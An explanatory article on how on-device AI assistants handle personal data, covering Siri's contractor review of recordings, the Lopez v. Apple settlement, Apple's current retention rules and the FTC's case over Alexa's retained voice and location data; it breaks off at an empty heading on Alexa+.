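# Privacy of user queries and personal data in language-model assistants on phones and computers

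## What an on-device assistant reads and where a query can go

An on-device assistant is software that comes with a phone, computer or speaker, answers spoken or typed requests, and does some or all of its processing on the device. Examples include Apple's Siri, Google's Gemini on Android phones and Amazon's Alexa. Early assistants matched requests to a fixed set of commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Newer ones run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. They can take open-ended questions and carry out tasks across several apps, drawing on the user's messages, calendar, photos and files. Apple (2026) said its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, could be used to find a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message or to pull a hotel confirmation number out of an old email.

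An on-device assistant adds context to what the user says before the model answers. Some of that context stays on the device, and some goes to a remote computer, where a company can log it, have a human reviewer read it or use it to train a later model.

### How the assistant works

The model on the device is small. Developers measure size in parameters, the internal numbers set during training. Apple has one local model with 3 billion parameters and another with 20 billion. The larger one does not fit in a phone's working memory, so the phone keeps it in slower storage and loads between 1 and 4 billion parameters, depending on the request. Server models can be far bigger. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest server model derives from a Google model of about 1.2 trillion parameters.

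Neither kind of model starts out with any information about the user's life. A layer of the operating system finds relevant items and places them in the prompt, the text that the model works from. Sullivan describes Apple's version, the System Orchestrator, as coordinating data from an index of the user's content, the screen and a set of app actions. The index is "semantic", so it can match by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for "clinic" can turn up an email that mentions only a doctor's name. Google's Magic Cue, a feature of recent Pixel phones, does similar work before the user asks for anything. According to Google's *Get personal suggestions on your Pixel with Magic Cue*, it processes new data while the phone charges and can then offer a flight time when a friend asks for it in a chat. Users choose which apps it draws on and whether it uses recent screen activity.

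An Android app can declare functions for assistants to use, such as searching email or creating a calendar event, and the operating system lists them for any assistant that has the right permission. In an example from Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a user wants the ingredients from a noodle recipe that a friend emailed added to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, extracts the ingredients from the result, and calls a second function in the shopping app. If an app has declared no suitable function, the assistant can operate the app's screen instead. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes an early version of this for food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps. This method affects privacy because the assistant can see whatever is on the screen, rather than only the defined data that a function returns.

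An assistant with server fallback sends a request to a server when the local model cannot handle it. According to 9to5Google, Google says it does this because some tasks need more reasoning and computing power than a phone has. Companies have built private cloud servers meant to keep even their own staff from seeing these requests, but the data still leaves the device.

### The personal data involved

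Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, divide language-model data into what users provide, what the system retrieves, and what developers collect from public sources. On-device assistants retrieve an unusually large amount of data, most of which the user never typed into the assistant and much of which other people wrote.

| Data | Where the assistant gets it | One thing it can reveal |
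|---|---|---|
| Words and audio | The request itself, through the keyboard or microphone | Who else is in the room |
| Messages and email | Messaging and mail apps, including text that others wrote | A secret a friend shared in confidence |
| Contacts | The address book, with nicknames and labels such as "my dad" | Who belongs to the user's family |
| Calendar | Appointments, invitations and lists of guests | A course of treatment, from repeated visits |
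| Photos | The photo library, with the names attached to faces | Who was with the user on a given day |
| Screen content | Whatever is open at the time, or recent activity | A bank balance |
| Location | Satellite positioning, or an estimate from the internet address | Where the user sleeps |
| Health records | Health apps, watches and records that a clinic shares | A diagnosis or prescription |
| Inferred facts | Summaries, memories and indexes that the system makes | A pregnancy the user never mentioned |

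Even short labels can reveal information about a user. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* lists context that a device may send with a request, including contact names and relationships, the names of people in photos, shared members of a household and the names of installed apps.

Inferred facts are a form of derived data, which is anything a system makes from the original data. In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes two ways an assistant might plan a dinner. It could search the user's messages when the request arrives, or it could read messages continuously and store a "memory" of facts that might prove useful later. The user would see the same result, but the second design creates a new and possibly very sensitive file that may remain after the user deletes the original messages. *A Longitudinal Measurement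 of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that some model providers' policies now include a related warning that a model may later reproduce personal information from a user's earlier input. Such reproduction blurs the line between data a person provided and data a system derived.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman at her office asks her phone, "When should I leave for my clinic appointment?" Depending on the device and settings, the phone either converts her speech to text itself or sends the audio to a server for conversion. The recording may also include the voice of a colleague talking nearby.

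The operating system then looks for context. Her calendar has an entry for Thursday at 2:40 labelled only "clinic", and several like it over the past two months. In an email, a fertility clinic confirms the time, gives the address and tells her not to eat beforehand. In a message, her partner offers to drive her home after the sedation. The phone also has her current location. Each item is fairly ordinary by itself, but anyone who saw them together could conclude that the couple is having fertility treatment, guess roughly what stage it has reached, and know where she will be on Thursday afternoon.

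Answering the question requires only the time, the address and her location. The selection layer determines how much of the rest goes into the prompt. Apple writes that its system aims to identify the data a model needs for the task, but users can do little to check how narrowly it selects. Ahmed (2026), in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*, found that the released Siri AI often shows which sources it is searching, such as messages or email. Users can therefore see where the system looked, but learn less about which passages it passed on.

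Once the prompt is ready, the system chooses between the local model and a server. Accounts of Siri AI differ on where this happens. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that's profoundly more capable'* (2026), based on a briefing by Apple executives in June, reports that the orchestrator makes the choice before anything goes to the cloud. Apple's privacy notice of October 2026 describes a request going to the company's private cloud servers, which analyze how best to respond, including whether the device can do the job. If the notice is right, a request can leave the phone even when the phone produces the answer.

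No model contains live traffic data, so the assistant has to query a map service, and that query includes a starting point and a destination. The street address of a fertility clinic reveals nearly as much as the email did. Green's main argument concerns queries like this one. A private server may protect the data while the model processes it, but the assistant may still disclose the same data in the searches it writes. In Green's dinner example, a badly designed assistant uploads thirty facts about the guests to a search engine to find one restaurant. A more careful assistant would send only the cuisine, the area and the number of seats.

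An assistant may send data that has no bearing on the question. CyberScoop reported that Yoav Magid, a researcher at the security company Lumia, tested an earlier version of Siri and found that it sent the user's location with every request, relevant or not, along with the names of installed apps related to the topic. A user can also pass a question to an outside chatbot. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* explains that for people signed in to ChatGPT, the policies of its maker, OpenAI, apply and allow the company to log requests and train on them.

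The answer itself can disclose private information. If the phone reads it aloud, colleagues hear the name of the clinic. If she asks the assistant to decline a meeting that afternoon, the reply goes to someone who has never seen her email. *InferPriv* (2026) studies such replies in a setting with no attacker. It counts a reply as a privacy violation if the recipient can work out a sensitive fact from it, whether the fact is stated or implied. For example, a reader could guess that she is going to a clinic from a note saying she cannot eat before 2:40 and will need a lift home.

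Copies of her request may remain after she has her answer. The phone can keep the conversation in a history, which may sync to her other devices. It can also add to its index or memory. The company can store the request, or facts about it such as its category and whether it succeeded. If her settings allow, employees or contractors may review samples of audio and transcripts that include hers. A reviewer can see more than the sentence she spoke. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* says that contact names or installed apps may accompany a request when they help grade the response. The company can then use logs and reviewed samples for training.

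### Answering, training and safety tuning

Answering a request does not change the model's parameters. The clinic's address is in the prompt and affects the reply, but nothing about it remains in the model afterwards, though a copy may remain in a log. Training does change the parameters. Removing one example's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting a log entry, and models sometimes memorize training text closely enough to reproduce it.

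Most of a language model's training happens before anyone uses the product. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. For an assistant, this data might be transcripts paired with correct interpretations, so the model learns that a user who says "leave for" is asking about a departure time. Another method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly.

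Safety tuning uses the same techniques to teach the model to refuse or avoid harmful outputs. Developers often also run a safety classifier, a separate model that flags possibly harmful queries or answers. Apple says that for its current models it uses supervised fine-tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning, adds guardrail models for particular languages, and employs people to probe for failures.

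Developers write many example queries themselves, but they also want real ones because invented queries are too tidy. People mumble, mix languages, change their minds mid-sentence and refer to a clinic by the name of its street. Real use also shows whether an answer worked, since a user who immediately rephrases a question probably did not get what they needed.

The case for using real queries is stronger for safety tuning, but the privacy risk is also greater. A classifier can miss a dangerous request in unexpected wording or block an innocent one. "How many of these can I take at once?" may come from a patient checking a label or from a person in danger, and developers need real examples of both to set the boundary well. Those examples concern illness, drugs, abuse and self-harm. People would least like a stranger to read these queries, and a flag from a classifier makes it more likely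 that someone will. Mireshghallah and Li report that all the major chatbot providers keep broad security exceptions that override their deletion rules, and that automated classifiers can trigger these exceptions.

Companies can reduce their dependence on users' text by buying data, paying volunteers or generating synthetic queries. They can also gather statistics from many phones under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result. Apple states that it does not use its users' private data or interactions to train its foundation models, the general models underneath its features. In its Siri notice, however, Apple says that data related to requests may help fine-tune Siri, Search and speech recognition models. The two statements are compatible because they concern different models, but someone who read only the first might assume that Apple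 never uses data from Siri requests to train any model.

### Bystanders and the norms of a setting

The woman with the appointment chose to ask the assistant, but her partner had no part in that choice. His offer to drive is in her messages and the treatment is partly his, so any server, reviewer or training set that receives her query may also receive facts about him. Economists call an effect on people who did not choose it an externality. The standard example is factory smoke drifting over a neighbour's garden. With assistants, the clearest case is bystanders, the people who appear in someone else's messages, photos or recordings. The user gets the benefit and controls the settings, while the bystander may not know that the assistant was involved. Externalities can also be good. A classifier trained on one person's flagged query may later protect someone who contributed no data.

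Green's dinner also has a bystander, a guest named Mike. The assistant needs to know about Mike's allergy to Sichuan pepper, but it can also see the private conversation in which the user learned that Mike was having an affair. In a test case from *IDP-Bench* (2026), a social worker named Jane has group photos and a chat thread that include five clients. Sharing them would reveal that the five use social services. When asked directly, a language model from Meta correctly named all five as people the disclosure would affect. An assistant carrying out an errand isn't asked such questions.

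Audio is harder to limit to the user than text, because a microphone records whoever is near it. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested whether models that process audio could attend only to the main speaker and decline questions about anyone else. Existing models protected bystanders poorly. A model fine-tuned to protect them was 47 percentage points more accurate on the bystander questions than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the problem is what developers train models to do.

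Mireshghallah and Li count bystanders as victims in some kinds of privacy incident, such as when a model infers a stranger's age or location. But for leaks through an assistant's retrieved documents and outgoing messages, they list only the user as the victim. The cases of Mike and the clinic patient's partner suggest that this is too narrow.

Consent does not help people in their position, and it may not help users much either. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that privacy notices rest on the false assumption that people can understand everything relevant when they agree. She had already proposed an alternative, contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which held that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. Some of those norms govern what is appropriate to reveal, and others govern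 where the information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates the first kind with a medical visit, where patients describe their physical condition but not their salary.

Under contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, such as medical confidentiality. When the clinic emails its patient, all five fit the setting. When her assistant reads the email to work out a travel time, the recipient is new, but the use is close to what a trusted secretary might do. If the assistant later draws on the email while drafting a note to her manager, it moves the information into a setting with different norms. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) uses a similar case, in which health details given for advice reappear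 in an email to a colleague. European data protection law covers part of this by restricting the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Contextual integrity is broader because it also takes into account who receives the information and on what terms. It covers the partner as well, since the information can be about someone other than the sender.

Such norms are difficult to turn into software. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) observes that existing attempts tend to fix the norms in advance, based on legal codes, surveys or the developers' own judgment, and that many amount to removing sensitive details from prompts. Removal would not solve the clinic case, because the sensitive detail is the address and the question can't be answered without it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a different approach, an instruction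 that makes the assistant consider who will receive a message before drafting it. For example, every guest can see a calendar event's description, and medical details don't belong in a family chat.

People's own norms are also uneven. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of one community's views on such disclosures, found that participants had detailed expectations of the assistant but much sparser ones of the company behind it. Keeping everything on the device also doesn't guarantee that an information flow is appropriate. A phone that never contacts a server can still breach the clinic's confidentiality by reading its name aloud in a shared office, while a server that computes the travel time and discards the email may preserve it.

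## Siri recordings: human review, the lawsuit and the rules in force now

On 26 July 2019 the Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to samples of Siri recordings, including some that users had never meant to make. Siri starts recording when it detects the wake phrase "Hey Siri", but other sounds can set it off by mistake. Ravia and Hammer (2024), in *Apple Sanctioned for Deleting Key Siri Recordings in Privacy Class Action*, mention a zipper as one alleged trigger. An accidental recording may contain no request, only nearby conversation. The anonymous worker behind the report, quoted by Silicon Republic, said that contractors had overheard medical information, drug deals and couples having sex.

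The contractors' job was to grade Siri's responses. Apple told the Guardian that it used less than 1% of daily activations for grading, that the clips typically lasted a few seconds, and that it did not associate them with the user's Apple ID, according to Slashdot's *Apple Contractors 'Regularly Hear Confidential Details' on Siri Recordings, Report Says* (2019). Reviewers worked in secure facilities and had a duty of confidentiality. However, some clips came with data about apps, contacts and location, according to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019). A contractor could therefore still receive details of people the user knew, even if the recording did not include the user's name.

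Accounts differ on how often reviewers heard anything private. IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings* summarizes an Irish Examiner interview with a second former contractor, who described a quota of more than 1,000 recordings a shift. The contractor said most were ordinary commands, with occasional personal data or snatches of conversation. This is less alarming than the Guardian's version, but both could be true. Neither worker gave a rate. If only one clip in a hundred was sensitive, a contractor on that quota would have heard about ten a shift.

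Apple suspended the grading programme within about a week. *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default* (Reisinger, 2019) reported that the company apologized on 28 August for not "fully living up to our high ideals". From that autumn, Apple would keep audio only from people who opted in, and its own employees would listen to it. Apple also promised to delete recordings that users had triggered by accident, according to Consumer Reports (2019).

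### The lawsuit and the settlement

Fumiko Lopez, a Californian who owned several Apple devices, sued on 7 August 2019, twelve days after the Guardian's article. Her class action, *Lopez v. Apple*, mainly alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after accidental activations, that Apple had shared them with contractors, and that the conversations had reached advertisers. Two plaintiffs said they saw advertisements for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after talking about them near their devices (Levine, 2026, *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement*).

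Apple denied wrongdoing on both counts, but the evidence was stronger for the claim about human review, because Apple had already acknowledged that people reviewed recordings. The advertising claim rested on a coincidence of timing, which an earlier web search or chance could also explain.

In February 2021 the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' amended complaint. A US federal court can hear a claim only from someone with a concrete injury, and Foley & Lardner's *Lopez v. Apple* explains that the harm the plaintiffs alleged was too speculative. They filed again the following month, and in September 2021 the court let part of the case go ahead. Anyone an assistant records by accident faces a similar difficulty in showing an injury, because only the company is likely to know that the recording exists.

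Apple had also deleted many of the recordings in this case. Ravia and Hammer report that it usually kept recordings for six months under a random identifier and for another 18 months without one, and kept a reviewed subset for up to five years. Apple did not suspend these deletions after Lopez sued. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Restricted on Siri Trial Defenses for Deleting Recordings* (2024) reported that Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim penalized the company in June 2024 by barring arguments that relied on gaps in the deleted data. Levine describes the penalty as an "adverse inference", an instruction to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt Apple, but the court rejected that description in a later order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc*. The court also wrote that the plaintiffs could no longer prove that Siri had falsely recorded them personally. Short retention normally protects users, but these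 deletions removed records that could have shown whom Siri had overheard.

The two sides settled on 31 December 2024. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), Apple agreed to pay $95 million while continuing to deny wrongdoing and liability. People in the United States who had owned a Siri device at any time since 17 September 2014 could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. They had to swear that Siri had activated by accident during a conversation they meant to be private, but they did not need a recording.

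Judge Jeffrey White signed the amended final approval of the settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) on 22 September 2025. An objector appealed in November, but the appeal was dismissed on 25 November, and payments began around 23 January 2026, according to Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*. Claimants received about $8.02 per device. Levine counts 2.19 million claims from an estimated 85.2 million eligible people, or fewer than 3%. The administrator accepted requests to replace expired payments until 3 September 2026 and expected to send replacements about two weeks later.

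The payment is a poor measure of the harm because it depended mainly on how many people claimed and for how many devices. If everyone eligible had claimed, the fund would have paid just over a dollar a person before legal fees. In *Plaintiffs' Counsel's Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Expenses* (2025), the plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that the fund was about 10% of the damages they might have won. That implies a possible total near $950 million, but no trial tested the estimate or established how many private conversations Apple had received.

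The settlement also required Apple to confirm that it had permanently deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, and to publish a page explaining the opt-in and what data Apple stores from people who accept. Both were due within six months of the settlement taking effect. A separate class action over delays to new Siri features, which did not involve recordings, has caused some confusion. *Apple settlement could mean a payout for some iPhone owners* (Revell, 2026) describes the $250 million settlement in that case.

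### The French investigation

The dispute continued in Europe after the US settlement. On 13 February 2025 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint with the Paris prosecutor. *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*, a written question to the government by the deputy Latombe, lists invasion of privacy and unlawful data processing among the complaint's grounds. The group was targeting Apple but formally filed the complaint "contre X", the French form for a complaint that names no defendant.

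The complaint's main witness is Thomas Le Bonniec, who graded Siri recordings in Ireland in 2019 for the subcontractor Globe Technical Services. According to Politico's *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*, he said that the job involved listening to thousands of recordings and that their contents could identify users. The article also mentions a French class action that the complaint helped to start.

On 6 October 2025 the prosecutor's office said it had referred the investigation to France's cybercrime office, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025). Apple said it had never used Siri data to create marketing profiles and had never sold it. That answers the advertising allegation, but SC World quotes Le Bonniec, the former contractor, as wanting to know how many recordings Apple had made since 2014 and where it stores them. The investigation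 was open at the time of those reports, and a referral is not a finding that Apple broke the law.

### What Apple keeps now

Apple's current rules, set out in two notices dated 26 October 2026, distinguish between the data it collects from every Siri user and the data it collects from users who opt in. The two opt-in settings are "Improve Siri and Dictation" and "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence". The table shows the default and what changes when a user opts in.

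| Data | By default | After opting in |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Apple does not store it | Apple may store it and have employees listen to samples |
| Text of requests | Apple stores search queries, unless the user turns that off | Apple may store all requests and have graders read samples |
| Conversation history in the Siri app | It syncs between devices in a form Apple cannot read | Apple collects it |
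| Category of request, whether it succeeded, device details | Apple may keep these for up to two years | The same |
| Approximate location | Apple may keep it for up to two years if the user has turned on location for Siri | The same |

Under the default rules, Apple stores the category and outcome of every Siri request, so even a question that the phone answers by itself can leave a record at the company. Apple may use this data to develop its products, including by fine-tuning the models behind Siri, Search, Voice Control, Translate and speech recognition. Users can turn off location sharing, but the notice lists no way to stop Apple from storing the category and outcome other than turning off the features themselves.

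Search queries are the main case in which Apple keeps a user's words without an opt-in. They include requests to search the web or play an album, and questions that need general knowledge. Apple may therefore keep a question someone asks Siri about a drug's side effects. Turning off Help Apple Improve Search prevents this, unless the user has opted in to one of the Improve Siri programmes. That setting is in a different menu from the settings for Siri recordings.

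If a user opts in to Improve Siri and Dictation, Apple also collects audio, transcripts, Siri's replies and the links the user opens from general knowledge searches. Apple may keep all of this for up to two years. It may keep the small subset that people have reviewed for longer, with no stated limit, whereas its earlier policy set a limit of five years. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio. Apple calls the people who read the other samples "graders" and does not promise that they are employees. Neither notice has a separate rule for recordings made by accidental activation, which Apple promised in 2019 to delete.

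One person's choice can also cover other people. Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off* explains that a HomePod, Apple's home speaker, starts with the setting of the iPhone or iPad used to set it up. If the owner opted in on that device, the setting can also apply to guests who never opted in, whether they ask the speaker for a song or are talking when it activates by mistake.

### What a changing identifier can hide

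Apple's main safeguard for request data and recordings users have opted in to sharing is a random identifier that the device generates and replaces several times an hour. The identifier is not tied to the user's Apple Account or email address. This is a change from the earlier system, in which Apple saved recordings for six months under a single random "Assistant ID", according to *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2024), a June 2024 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

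A fixed identifier lets anyone who holds the records group them by person, even if no entry contains a name. Six months of requests under one ID might include a daily alarm, messages to the same few relatives and repeated directions to one hospital. If any request does contain the user's name, all the others can be linked to that person. If the identifier changes more than once an hour, a name in one request exposes only the requests made within that part of the hour. Even two changes an hour would divide the six months among more than 8,600 identifiers, making it much harder for an employee browsing the records, or a thief who copied them, to build up a picture of one person's life.

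The identifier only labels the record, though, and doesn't change its contents. If a man says, "Text Hannah Brandt that my biopsy came back and it's lymphoma," the record contains a full name and a diagnosis, and both remain however often Apple changes the identifier. The audio also contains the man's voice, which a colleague or relative might recognize. Hannah Brandt has even less protection than he does, because the identifier stands in only for the speaker and her name is in the text.

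Siri's history supports this objection. The recordings that contractors heard in 2019 had no Apple ID attached, but Le Bonniec said they could still identify people. Frequent changes would have stopped a contractor from collecting one user's clips over several months, but not from understanding a single revealing clip. To prevent that, Apple would have to remove names and other details from the recording or transcript, or not collect the recording at all.

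The protection is also weaker for some of the data sent with a request. For contextual data such as contact nicknames, Apple promises a random identifier but does not say that the identifier changes. If an unusual set of nicknames appeared in many records, it could itself be used to link them to the same user. Apple says it uses this data only to judge whether Siri understood a request and to help the user's devices recognize what the user says.

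Unlinking records also has a drawback for users. If Apple cannot tell which account a record came from, it will probably struggle to find a person's records when that person wants them deleted. The deletion control described in Apple's notices applies to transcripts stored on the device.

### Fine-tuning and the foundation models

Apple promises not to train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions, yet under these rules it fine-tunes models on Siri requests. The changing identifier does not resolve this, because a Siri request is still an interaction. The promise and the rules are consistent only if the fine-tuned models are separate from the foundation models, or if "training" in the promise means building the general model, not adjusting it later for a product.

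Speech recognition can use its own model, so it is easy to accept that this model is separate from Apple's foundation models. Separation is less clear for Siri, because the new Siri AI runs on the foundation models and Apple lists "Siri" among the things it may fine-tune without saying which of Siri's models it means. Private Cloud Compute, the server system that handles many Siri AI requests, does not store them, which limits what could reach a training set. Apple can also learn from phones in aggregate without collecting their text. As worded, the promise and the notices do not contradict each other, but the notices leave open whether the Siri models that Apple fine-tunes are separate from its foundation models.

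To keep the words of Siri requests out of fine-tuning, a user has to decline the two Improve Siri settings and turn off Help Apple Improve Search. Apple can still use the category and outcome of each request.

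## Alexa: retained voice and location data, and the end of local processing

In May 2023 the US government sued Amazon for keeping transcripts and location data that Alexa users had asked it to delete. Alexa is the assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers and in a phone app. An Echo listens on the device for a wake word, usually "Alexa", then sends the request to Amazon's servers, which transcribe it and work out a response. In March 2025 Amazon removed a setting that let some owners keep the audio of their requests on the device. Those owners now depend on Amazon to delete their recordings.

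### The 2023 complaint

The Justice Department filed the case on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, traces the case to a 2019 complaint by organizations including Fairplay and the Center for Digital Democracy. The government relied on the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts what online services may do with data from children under 13.

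More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Each profile held the child's name, birth date and gender, and Amazon linked it to audio and transcripts of what the child had said. By default, Amazon kept the audio and transcripts forever, even if the child had stopped using Alexa years before. Adults had the same default. In a 2019 letter to Senator Chris Coons, Amazon confirmed that it kept recordings and transcripts until the customer chose to delete them.

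COPPA allows a company to keep a child's data only as long as the original purpose reasonably requires. Amazon gave three reasons for keeping recordings indefinitely: to respond to children's commands, to let parents review them, and to improve speech recognition. The government replied that a response takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever. Its point about responses is hard to dispute, but its point about speech recognition is less certain because it offered no measurement of how much accuracy Alexa would lose if Amazon deleted recordings after a fixed period, such as a year.

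Until mid-2019, when parents asked Amazon to delete voice recordings, it often deleted the audio but kept the transcripts in other data stores and used them to improve its products. The play button and the text disappeared from the user's screen, so a parent who checked would have thought that the audio and transcript were both gone.

A similar problem affected location data for longer. The Alexa app can collect a phone's location to answer questions about weather or nearby restaurants. In February 2018, Amazon found that some of this data remained in secondary storage after users had deleted it. Amazon recorded the problem as fixed in October 2018, discovered in April 2019 that it was not, and took corrective action that September. It found more deletion errors on several occasions up to early 2022. According to the complaint, Amazon never told the affected users.

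Amazon also gave too many employees access to users' voice recordings. Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 employees had access, and about half had no business need for it. Many of these employees did not work on Alexa products, whereas Apple's contractors heard Siri recordings because their job was to grade them.

### Why training was part of the harm

Children's speech differs from adults', so their recordings were especially useful for teaching Alexa to understand children, which gave Amazon a commercial reason to keep them. The government argued that using information without permission injures a person's privacy in itself, and that users could not avoid the injury because they could not check whether Amazon had deleted their data. Under this theory, the government did not have to show that a recording had leaked or that anyone had lost money.

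When the FTC announced the case, the director of its consumer protection bureau said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, and "certainly not to train their algorithms". The FTC also warned other businesses against making privacy promises while secretly using customers' data for something else.

The government objected only to training on data that Amazon had kept too long or that parents had asked it to delete, not to all training on children's speech. Amazon still trains models on children's requests, and it tells parents so in its current rules.

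### What a location history reveals

One location point might show only that a phone was on a certain street at three in the afternoon, but a few weeks of points show much more. The place where the phone spends most nights is probably the owner's home, and where it spends most weekdays is probably work. Visits to an oncology clinic every third Monday suggest chemotherapy, and an hour at a mosque every Friday suggests the owner's religion.

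Removing the name from a location history does little to hide whose it is, because the pattern of places can identify the person. Few people share both a home and a workplace with anyone else, and property records can connect a home address to a name.

In *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) measured how distinctive people's movements are, using 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a European country. The records contained no names and located people only to the nearest phone antenna and the hour. Four random points were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half. By the researchers' formula, making the records ten times coarser reduces the proportion of people who stand out by only about a fifth.

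The researchers did not attach names to the records. Doing so would require knowing where a person had been at about four different times, which dated photos or card receipts might show. A colleague or former partner would often know this already.

The government did not report that anyone had identified an Alexa user in this way, or say how many location points Amazon had kept for each person. An app that checks location mainly for weather and restaurants might leave a patchy record, but the phone records in the study were patchy too, showing a location only when someone called or texted.

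### What the settlement required

Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the court entered the agreed order in July 2023. The penalty was $25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The money went to the US Treasury. The complaint listed Amazon's annual revenue as more than $380 billion, so the penalty equaled about 35 minutes of revenue.

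The changes to Amazon's practices probably matter more. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023) requires Amazon to find child profiles that have been inactive for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it. Amazon must also honour requests to delete voice recordings, full transcripts and location data, and must not mislead users about any of this. It must run a privacy programme for 20 years, but only for location data. The order also applies to any comparable successor to Alexa.

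After Amazon deletes data under the order, one clause bars it from using that data to create or improve a "data product", a term that includes models, inferred facts and other tools built from the data. But the same clause allows Amazon to keep using any data product it made before the deletion.

Amazon could keep using models it had already trained on the retained data. If it trained a speech model in March on a girl's recordings and her mother deleted them in April, Amazon could not use the recordings to train another model in May. But it could keep the March model, and the clause does not prohibit building the next version on top of it. The FTC announced that the order would prohibit Amazon from using such data to train its algorithms, but this is true only of training after the deletion.

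The order also exempts some location records from its deletion rules. An exempt record must have no link to other personal information and must give coordinates to fewer than three decimal places, so it is accurate to about a kilometre at best. The first condition probably protects people more, because it rules out links to device identifiers, which the order counts as personal information. Without a lasting identifier, records are hard to group by person, as with Siri requests.

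### The withdrawn setting

On 28 March 2025 Amazon ended "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", an option that kept the audio of requests on the device. Only US customers with the device set to English could use it, and only on the Echo Show 15, the Echo Show 10 and the fourth-generation Echo Dot. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported that, according to Amazon, fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. Amazon had sold well over 100 million Echo devices by 2023, so this could still have been thousands of people.

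The option kept only part of Alexa's processing on the device. According to TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests*, the device converted speech to text, sent the text to Amazon's servers and deleted the audio. Amazon still received the words of each request, but not the speaker's voice or the sounds in the room. This made a real difference for a bystander talking nearby or a child whose voice is recognizable.

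Amazon moved users of the option to the "Don't save recordings" setting. Under this setting, the audio goes to Amazon's servers, and Amazon deletes it after processing the request. The table compares the withdrawn option with the remaining settings, as described in Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

| Setting | Audio | Text of requests |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic deletion | Amazon keeps it until the user deletes it | Amazon keeps it until the user deletes it |
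| Automatic deletion | Amazon deletes it after 3 or 18 months | Amazon deletes it after 3 or 18 months |
| Don't save recordings | Amazon receives it, then deletes it after processing | Amazon keeps it for 30 days after the last request in a chat |
| Do Not Send (withdrawn) | It stayed on the device, which then deleted it | The device sent it to Amazon |

If a user chooses "Don't save recordings," Amazon still keeps a transcript for at least 30 days unless the user deletes it sooner. Amazon says it does this so that users can review their transcripts and it can improve its services. The setting also deletes every voice ID on the account. A voice ID is a model of a person's voice that Alexa uses to tell household members apart. Without voice IDs, Alexa can still answer general requests, but users lose music, shopping and reminder features that depend on recognizing the speaker, according to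 Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*.

### Amazon's reasons and the reply

Amazon told customers it was ending the option because Alexa's new generative features rely on processing in its cloud. It also said it was focusing on the privacy controls customers used most. Umar Iqbal, a researcher interviewed by WashU, agreed that speakers and phones lack the computing power for large models. But he criticized Amazon for not being open enough about what happens to the recordings, and said users should control how a company processes and deletes their data.

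The computing argument explains why Amazon needs the words of a request, but it is a weaker reason to send the audio, because these three devices could already turn speech into text and a language model on a server can work from text. TechRadar suggests that Alexa's newer models may also need the user's tone of voice. That could justify sending audio for people who want the new features, but people who never signed up for them also lost the option to keep their audio on the device.

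Low use is a better reason, since maintaining separate speech software for a few thousand people costs money. But low use is weak evidence that customers did not care, because most Echo owners could not have used the option, and those who could had to find it in the settings.

Some local processing remains. On supported devices, Alexa can listen for coughing or snoring without sending audio to the cloud. Local Voice Control can turn on lights when the internet is down, but the device uploads the recording of the request once the connection returns.

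### Alexa+

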